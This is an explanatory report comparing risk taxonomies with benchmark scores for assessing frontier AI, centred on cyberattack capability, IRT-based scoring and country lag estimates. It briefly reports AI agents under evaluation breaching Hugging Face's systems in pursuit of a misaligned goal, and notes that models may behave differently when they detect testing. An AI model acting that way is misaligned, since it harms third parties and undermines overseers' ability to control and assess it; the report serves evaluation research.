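# Risk taxonomies and benchmark-led evaluation of frontier AI models

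## What a risk list and a test score each tell an evaluator

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that developers build on them. Public bodies assess the danger of these models in two ways. Some start with a risk taxonomy, an ordered list of possible harms, and gather evidence on each one. Others start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and use the scores to judge how a model ranks or how dangerous it is. International scientific panels tend to use taxonomies, while government testing institutes tend to use benchmarks. Chinese institutions have produced examples of both. Officials can reach quite different views of the same model depending on which method they rely on.

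### The bodies that assess frontier AI

Two international groups review evidence that others have produced. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts and covered only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and a wider brief, in August 2025. The panel's preliminary report, released in July 2026, covers topics from economics to culture and child safety (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel plans to publish its first full report in 2027.

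National institutes do the testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests leading models before and after release. Its subjects include cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and publishes benchmark scores for American and Chinese models. The two institutes also test together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers the hacking skills of a Chinese model.

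China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, an official classification of AI risks now in its third version. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, develops models and tests them for dangerous abilities. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, works on AI safety and governance, and a staff member helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. Beijing-AISI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is separate from the UK institute that shares the abbreviation AISI.

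### Risk, capability and the ways of measuring them

These bodies use mostly the same terms, but not always with exactly the same meanings. The meaning of "frontier AI" itself is flexible and changes as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report that Beijing-AISI co-led, includes models at the forefront of a specialised field as well as general-purpose ones, and sets no minimum size or computing power.

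A hazard is any event or activity that could cause harm. Risk, in the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected loss = probability of the harm × size of the harm

A power company that faces a one in 100 chance each year of an intrusion costing £10 million has an expected loss of £100,000 a year. A one in 10,000 chance each year of a blackout costing £1 billion gives the same expected loss, but a regulator might well consider the blackout more serious. Keeping probability and severity separate preserves that difference. The more basic problem for most harms from frontier AI is that nobody has a well-founded number for either.

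Capability is what a model can do, and how well, under stated conditions. Evaluators usually measure it by pushing the model to do its best. Propensity is what the model tends to do without that push. A model may be able to break into a computer network but never try. Another may often ignore its instructions but lack the skill to do much damage.

Evaluators use several tools besides benchmarks to get from a list of hazards to a judgement about risk. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an actor or a failure would lead to a particular harm. An uplift study compares how well people do a risky task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI help. If 30% of novices with the model succeed and 20% of novices with only a search engine do, the uplift is ten percentage points. In red teaming, testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail, and they can adapt their approach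 to the system, which a fixed benchmark does not allow. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, chosen in advance, that requires a stated action, such as delaying a release.

### A cyberattack as an entry in a list

AI-assisted cyberattack is a convenient case for comparing the two methods, because there is plenty of material for both. The *International AI Safety Report* covers it in a separate section under malicious use. The report identifies the attackers as criminal and state-linked groups, which already use general-purpose AI, and less skilled people, who can buy ready-made AI tools on underground markets. The harms it lists include data theft, attacks on critical infrastructure, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It also marks where AI can help in the attack chain, which runs from reconnaissance, through finding and exploiting a weakness,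 to stealing or destroying something.

The entry includes very different kinds of evidence. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Security firms supplied trend figures, including an 87% rise in one year in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations. Bengio and colleagues judge AI's contribution to data and credential theft, the category that includes ransomware, to be limited and probably secondary to other causes, and they do not attribute the rise to AI. They add that better detection can also make attacks appear to increase.

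The entry describes who attacks, what they damage and how firm the evidence is. It does not give a probability or a threshold at which anyone must act, and an official could not use it to judge whether releasing a particular model would make attacks more likely.

Entries in a risk list also go out of date. The evidence in the 2026 edition stops in December 2025, when AI systems still lost track of what they were doing in long, multi-stage attacks and no one had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a small company network from start to finish. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

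The Hugging Face breach is also hard to classify on the list because the attacker was the AI system. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) discusses the breach under loss of control, by which the panel means that people can no longer reliably steer, constrain or shut down an autonomous AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* puts cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, so an evaluator who works through the entries separately could file the breach under one and overlook the other. Qiao and colleagues, who sort risks into five areas by impact, concede that a single incident often falls into several.

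### The same cyberattack as a score

A hacking benchmark starts from tasks. UK AISI has used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must get past a system's defences to find hidden information, and has graded them by difficulty. The institute's results from spring 2026, in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, look like this at the expert level:

| Model | Average success rate on expert tasks |
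|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The test scores give information that the list entry lacks. They cover named models, other testers can in principle repeat them, and they show change over months. The gap between the top two models is within the margin of error, so the table does not show which is better at hacking. Every current frontier model had solved the basic tasks by February 2026. Once every model gets full marks, a test can no longer distinguish between them, and evaluators have to write harder tasks.

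The meaning of a test score depends heavily on the scoring rule. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 22 short, well-scoped challenges, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of them at least once. This measure can be much higher than an average success rate. A model that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts at a task has a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of succeeding at least once in ten. The higher figure matters if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one matters if the first failed attempt would expose the attacker. Evaluators need a threat model as well as the score to decide which attacker to worry about.

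Single-task tests also don't show whether a model can carry out the steps in sequence. To test this, UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to get through on its own. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

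That is strong evidence of capability, but it is limited by the test conditions. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute had itself noted in July that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and penalties for setting off alerts.

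Even a flawless range would not measure most of what the list entry covers: who wants to attack, whether they can get hold of the model, which victims are exposed and how much an intrusion would cost them. It would not measure the model's propensity either. A hacking score bears only on capability, which is one of three conditions that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said came together in the Hugging Face breach. The others were a misaligned goal and an environment that allowed it to be pursued.

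Officials nevertheless move from capability to risk, and often have to. In December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had advised on the ranges, warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC can draw on its own knowledge of attackers. To reach the same conclusion, someone with only the range result would have to assume that attackers will obtain a comparable model without safeguards, that real networks are no harder than the simulated one, and that defenders will gain less from the same models than attackers do. The last assumption is far from settled. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a government unit that is exploring the use of frontier models to protect public-sector networks.

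### Turning one into the other

An evaluator can use both taxonomies and benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues class taxonomies as a method for identifying risks and benchmarks as a method for analysing them, so the two belong to successive stages of one process. To turn the cyberattack entry into a benchmark, an evaluator writes a threat model, picks out the steps where AI might help, devises tasks that represent those steps and decides how to score them. Crossing a threshold score can then trigger an action.

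Each benchmark usually covers one step of a risk scenario and leaves out much of the rest. ExploitBench, which CAISI and UK AISI used on the Chinese model, measures whether a model can develop a complete, working exploit once testers have given it a vulnerability. CyberGym measures whether a model can trigger known vulnerabilities in real software. CyberSOCEval measures how well a model analyses the behaviour of malicious software, which is mostly a defender's job. None of them has a task for choosing a victim or collecting a ransom.

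A set of tests also implies a risk taxonomy, because whoever assembles it has to decide which dangers to test for. Irregular's 22 short challenges cover three domains: network attack simulation, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion. They leave out phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords or money, although this is where Bengio and colleagues find AI most likely to be contributing to the rise in attacks. (They deal with it mainly under scams and fraud.) A model could therefore score zero on all 22 challenges and still be very useful to a scammer. Readers can spot such an omission, and object to it, more easily in a written list than in a test suite whose output is a number.

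### Where the two approaches part

If each method can feed the other, the disagreement is about which should carry the conclusion, and it turns on three questions.

One open question is whether test scores measure danger. The argument for using them is that an attack requires skill, so a rising score gives warning before anyone is hurt, while incident reports come afterwards. The argument against is that test conditions differ from real use, and that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested and may behave differently then. How well scores predict harm is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it.

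Another question is whether risk lists can guide decisions. A broad list reduces the chance of being surprised by a risk, but a minister with a limited budget or a company with a release date also needs to know which risks to address first and where to stop. The *International AI Safety Report* deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Qiao and colleagues go further and match responses to each risk's urgency and severity, which someone has to judge, often with little data.

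Qiao and colleagues want countries to share a risk vocabulary and safety evaluations whose results other countries can compare and review. Sharing evaluations is difficult because test questions lose their value if they leak into training data, and a government may be reluctant to show others how well a model attacks networks like its own. Sharing a vocabulary is difficult because existing documents define the same terms differently. In the *International AI Safety Report*, "systemic risk" means harm from the wide use of AI across society, such as disruption to the labour market, but in the EU's AI Act it means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Two officials could therefore agree that systemic risk is the priority and have different dangers in mind.

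## The case for starting from a broad list of risks

The main argument for taxonomy-led assessment is that it covers more risks. An evaluator who starts from existing tests learns only about the dangers those tests cover, while one who starts from a list of possible harms has to look for evidence on every item, including harms that no test of a model could measure. How well this works depends a good deal on who compiles the list and what they do when there is little evidence.

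### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit wanted a shared evidence base on advanced AI, and the resulting report is closer to a literature review than an inspection. A team of more than 30 people writes it under Yoshua Bengio, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A group of senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel then receive a full draft. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members. The published list includes China but not the United States.

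According to Bengio and colleagues, the nominees on the advisory panel give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. This protects the text from line-by-line bargaining between governments, but it also means that no government has endorsed the findings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose products are under discussion, also reviewed the 2026 edition. Leaving out policy recommendations probably helps to keep such a mixed group together, since experts can agree that a risk exists while their governments disagree about regulating it.

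The 2026 edition has eight entries in three categories:

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

The categories are based on the source of the harm. Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do damage, for example by cloning someone's voice to trick a relative into sending money, or by asking a model for help with a pathogen. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation (a reliability problem) or a system that nobody can steer or shut down (a loss-of-control problem). Systemic risks come from AI's wide use, and can arise even when every system works as intended and nobody misuses one.

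Every entry covers the same topics, including what has changed since the previous edition, what evidence is missing and which countermeasures exist. Having to cover missing evidence in every entry is useful because it makes the writers look for gaps even in well-studied areas. In the entry on weapons, for instance, they report that evaluators have given less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

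The list is still a selection. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which Bengio and colleagues dropped to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left the wider concerns to other bodies, including the UN panel.

### One entry with tests and one without

Evaluators have tested models' hacking skills heavily, so there are many competition results and benchmark scores for the cyberattack entry. The results are mixed. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

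Test results show what attackers could do with AI. To judge what AI has changed in practice, Bengio and colleagues set the trend in each kind of attack beside reports of attackers using AI, and then grade how far AI is likely to explain the trend:

| Activity | Trend, 2024–2025 | AI's part in the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | Sustained high levels | Likely contributed |
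| Data and credential theft | Increase | Limited, probably secondary to other factors |
| Developing attacks | Increase | Appears to have contributed, but probably secondary |

Phishing, which Irregular's hacking challenges left out, gets the highest grade because AI can clearly do the work and several sources report many attackers using it.

The entry on labour markets has no equivalent of a hacking test. A benchmark can measure whether a model translates a page as well as a professional, but not whether the professional will keep her job. Suppose an agency employs 10 translators and AI lets each do 25% more work. With the same model and the same test score, the agency would need only 8 translators if orders did not change, but 12 if cheaper translation brought in 50% more orders.

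The labour entry therefore relies on evidence about people and firms. Bengio and colleagues estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to AI, meaning they include tasks that AI could perform or assist with. Adoption ranges from over half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore to under 10% in many poorer countries. Most experiments on productivity in real workplaces find gains of 15–30%.

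National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that since late 2022, employment had fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. On one freelance platform, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. These results are compatible because early-career workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a drop in their employment may barely affect the national total.

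The entry reports that some economists expect AI to have modest effects in the future, while others expect large falls in wages and employment. It attributes much of this disagreement to whether they assume that AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether they expect new kinds of work to appear. This is more useful to a finance ministry than an averaged forecast, because the ministry can watch which assumption is coming true. The data are weaker, since most studies use exposure to AI as a stand-in for actual use. Figures on use by occupation are scarce, particularly outside the United States.

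### The UN panel's wider list

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), released on 1 July, covers more ground than the Safety Report and divides it differently. Its seven domains are areas of science, life and policy:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
- science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
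- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Eight cross-domain findings come first. One is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them, and another is that only a handful of actors have trained frontier models.

Arranging risks by domain leaves room for benefits, because a domain such as health is not itself a harm. Under security, the panel warns that frontier models can find software flaws for attackers, but it also reports that advanced models helped raise the number of security bugs fixed in Firefox from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

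The wider scope also covers harms that the Safety Report does not list separately, such as unequal access to AI and poor performance in most of the world's languages. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a statement that the patient received insecticides.

A broader list of risks tends to cover each one in less depth. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats labour markets briefly, and one of its inferences is shaky. Employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show near-zero effects. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may well be true, but the US figure covers only one age group,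 and the national US study that Bengio and colleagues cite also found no overall effect. The contrast could therefore be between young workers and the whole workforce instead of between two countries.

The panel names seven areas where the evidence is too weak to draw conclusions, including whether time saved on individual tasks will produce growth across the economy and how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. Members broadly agree with the findings but do not have to endorse every point. The General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI, so its otherwise very broad survey leaves out autonomous weapons.

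The UN panel and the Safety Report agree on much, including what both call the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act well but may be too late by the time they have it. Their agreement counts for less than it would if the two projects were independent. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the Safety Report and also sit on the panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report several times as evidence.

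### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Any committee's list of risks reflects that committee's interests and mandate. Pooling many lists can reduce this problem. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The database has grown quickly, from over 700 risks when MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* introduced it to over 1,600 from 65 frameworks in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025).

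These totals count entries, many of which presumably describe the same danger in different words. The repository's 1,725 entries average about 72 for each of its 24 subdomains. A rising total therefore shows that people are publishing more risk lists, but only sometimes that they have thought of a new risk.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* fully describes the two ways the researchers classify the entries. One of them, the causal taxonomy, records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Each of these has a third option, "other", for unclear cases, which gives 27 possible combinations.

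The domain taxonomy sorts the same entries by subject:

| Domain | Subdomains | Example of a subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaking or inferring sensitive information |
| Misinformation | 2 | Loss of a shared view of reality |
| Malicious actors | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
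| Socioeconomic and environmental | 6 | Increased inequality and worse jobs |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Risks from several AI systems interacting |

With both labels, a user can narrow a search to, say, privacy harms that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment, without having to read 74 frameworks. A hospital buying a chatbot might start with those harms, while a police force would be more interested in harms that people cause intentionally.

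### The argument from coverage

The argument for beginning with lists like these runs as follows:

1. Harms that nobody measures still occur.
2. Some harms arise from the way people deploy a model, and tests of the model alone will miss them.
3. A list of harms shows which of them have no test.
4. A body that is responsible for the whole range of harms should therefore begin with a list and fit its tests into it.

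Some harms occur without being measured, and fake sexual imagery is a clear example. Victims are often reluctant to report it, so there are no reliable statistics on how common it is, and a benchmark of image quality would not show this either. One of the better figures that Bengio and colleagues found comes from a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. But a list of risks can also contain harms that never happen, so an entry is only a reason to look for evidence.

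A field experiment in Türkiye, described by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives the claim about deployment some further support. Nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with or without AI. Students with an ordinary chat interface did 48% better in practice than those without AI, and students with a tutoring system that gave hints and worked through the steps did 127% better. When researchers assessed them later, the students who had used the ordinary interface underperformed, a harm that the practice results alone would not have revealed. The tutoring design reduced this harm.

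Harm can also build up in the user. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they began using AI support. No test of the diagnostic model could have detected this effect, because the change was in the clinicians' own skill. A more accurate model would not obviously help, and might worsen the effect by giving doctors less reason to practise. This is one result in a young field, and Bengio and colleagues call for more studies.

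Supporters of testing can reply that evaluators should test the whole deployed system. The UN panel agrees that evaluations should include the tools, the environment and the users as well as the model. That would catch some of the harms. The Turkish experiment was itself a test, and a school authority could run a similar one before buying a chatbot. But such trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases, and they cannot measure some effects, such as those on a national labour market, before a model comes out.

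An evaluator can find gaps in testing by listing each harm beside the tests available for it. A suite of hacking challenges, for example, would cover part of one or two of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. The same technique works on AI governance documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the MIT researchers and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped over 1,000 of these documents to several taxonomies to find out which risks and countermeasures they cover.

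The technique only works for harms that somebody has already written down, so a danger missing from all 74 frameworks would also be missing from the repository. Open-ended experiments with models may be a better way to find such dangers, which is one reason for people who compile risk lists to keep talking to testers.

The case for starting from a broad list is strongest for bodies with broad duties. A government is responsible for schools, hospitals, jobs and computer networks, and it would be negligent to wait for a benchmark in each area. The case is weaker for a testing institute with a narrow remit and a short deadline, because someone else has already decided which harms it should examine.

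### When the categories overlap

Lists of risks disagree about where things belong, and critics can fairly ask how much a classification is worth if the picture changes with the headings. Sorting three events by the definitions in each scheme gives an idea of the problem:

| Event | Safety Report | UN panel | MIT, by cause | MIT, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to write malware | Malicious use | Security | Human, intentional, after deployment | Malicious actors |
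| An AI agent under evaluation breaks into another company's network | Malfunctions | Security | AI, intentional, before deployment | AI system safety |
| Employers stop hiring junior writers because AI does the work | Systemic risks | Economy | Human, intent debatable, after deployment | Socioeconomic |

The second event, at Hugging Face, falls under the same UN panel heading as the criminal's malware, which makes the two look like one growing threat to computer networks. The Safety Report puts them in separate categories, so a reader sees a crime problem and an engineering problem.

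Grouping risks by effect and grouping them by cause are both accurate, but they suit different people. Someone defending a network has to stop an intrusion whatever caused it, so grouping by effect is more practical. Someone trying to prevent the next intrusion needs to know the cause, because arrests can stop criminals but not a badly trained agent, which has to be retrained. It is dangerous for officials to use only one grouping and assume it is the natural one.

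In practice, few schemes classify risks by a single principle. Slattery presents the repository's domain taxonomy as a classification by effect, yet one of the seven domains is "Malicious Actors", which describes who causes the harm. Similarly, the Safety Report lists manipulation under malicious use, but the entry also covers companion chatbots that make users dependent without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues address this by referring readers to the entry on human autonomy.

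Overlapping entries do little harm when people use the list to look for gaps, since a danger listed twice just gets examined twice. They can badly mislead people who use the list to count or rank risks. If a ransomware attack appears under both fraud and cyberattacks, anyone who adds up the two categories will count it twice, and a ministry that divides its budget by the number of entries under each heading will give more money to dangers that are listed under more names.

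A partial remedy is to give each case several labels and keep the labels separate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of real cases, offers one scheme for harms and sectors, another for the technical failures behind incidents, and the MIT taxonomies. Using several schemes takes more work, and the schemes change. The database's description of MIT's domain taxonomy lists 23 specific categories, but the current version has 24, so an analyst who compares incidents across years has to check whether an apparent trend only reflects a change in the categories.

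## The case for starting from benchmark scores

Benchmark scores cover far fewer harms than a risk list, but they let an official compare named models on the same tasks within weeks of a release. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are a good public example. In May 2026, CAISI concluded that the most capable Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier, though this finding is disputed.

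### From 19 benchmarks to one figure

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and the first results came out in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance, and others measured traits such as resistance to attack and agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

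In December, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on eight capability benchmarks. Four of them show how uneven the results were (in per cent):

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
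| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking was far behind GPT-5 in hacking, about level with it in general knowledge and slightly ahead in competition mathematics. CAISI gave no overall score, so anyone who wanted one had to decide how much each result should count.

The next assessment, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, did include an overall score. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five domains, listed here from DeepSeek V4's largest deficit against GPT-5.5 to its smallest:

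| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
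| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Combined score | All five | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

Two of the nine benchmarks are held out, meaning their questions are not public, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on them. One is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The other is PortBench, CAISI's own test of whether a model can rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. The combined score put DeepSeek V4 at roughly the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

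### How item response theory combines the scores

CAISI's combined score uses item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. The calculation goes like this:

1. Record whether each model succeeded at each task it attempted. For the DeepSeek V4 assessment, CAISI used results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones.
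2. Give each model *i* an unknown ability θᵢ, and each task *j* an unknown difficulty δⱼ.
3. Assume that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two: pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).
4. Find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results.

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If only the strongest models solve a task, the fit gives it a high difficulty, so solving it is evidence of high ability. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of them take overlapping sets of tests. This lets CAISI keep older models on the same chart after moving to harder benchmarks.

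CAISI chose the simplest version of IRT, with one number per task, because it is easy to use and predicts results well. More elaborate versions also estimate how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. Otherwise the 489 problems in SWE-Bench Verified would far outweigh the 30 in OTIS-AIME-2025.

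The last step is a change of units. CAISI stretches the scale so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, as in chess ratings, and it borrows the chess name, Elo, for the result. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) For two models that attempt the same task:

ratio of their odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 are almost exactly 200 points apart, which gives a ratio of 10^0.5, or about 3.16. Suppose Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of solving some task. Its odds are 1, so DeepSeek V4's odds are 1/3.16, or 0.316, and its chance of success is 0.316/1.316, or 24%. The same sum for easier tasks gives smaller differences:

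| Stronger model's chance | Its odds | Odds 200 points lower | Weaker model's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.316 | 24% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.85 | 74% |
| 99% | 99 | 31.3 | 97% |

A model that trails by 200 points therefore scores 26 percentage points lower on the hardest of these tasks, 16 lower on the middle one and only 2 lower on the easiest. Two models can get almost the same score on a test that is easy for both and still differ widely on a harder one.

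### How a score becomes a lag

To get from points to months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the procedure. A model counts as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support step-by-step reasoning. The lag is the horizontal distance on the chart:

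lag = release date of the Chinese model − date when American models reached the same score

The ±28-point uncertainty in DeepSeek V4's score changes the answer by only about two weeks. The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 roughly imply that American models climbed from about 800 points to 1,260 in those eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. The choice of benchmarks probably matters much more than this uncertainty.

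GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, lagged behind US models by less in hacking than in overall capabilities. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. On a separate scale that CAISI fitted for hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the lag was four months.

China appeared to have closed two months of the overall gap since May, but some of this may come from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that both took. The exception was CTF-Archive-Diamond, on which GLM-5.2 led by 39% to 32%. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek V4's weakest tests, and added ExploitBench, which DeepSeek V4 had not taken.

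### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the hacking skills of Moonshot AI's next large model, Kimi K3. ExploitBench contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model receives the patch that fixes each one. The model scores points for 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, so a score of 32% means 32% of the available milestones, not 32% of the vulnerabilities.

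The two institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. NIST gives these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, full code execution | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
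| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models completed it in six or seven. The network is easier than a real one, but Kimi K3 got through it without help. The model is therefore of some use to an attacker, which a reader who saw only the row for full code execution might have missed.

Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the number of tests, and Kimi K3's combined cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. NIST therefore gives the score a wider margin of error. The margin covers chance variation, but it can't show whether a model that is poor at browser exploits is equally poor at other kinds of hacking.

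### METR's time horizon

Few people know intuitively what 200 points on an ability scale means. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. It records how long people need for each task, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

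This is close to IRT, but uses human time instead of an estimated difficulty. A 50% success rate is not much use where failure has serious consequences, and METR also produces a version with an 80% success rate. foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the horizons are shorter in that version but still grow exponentially.

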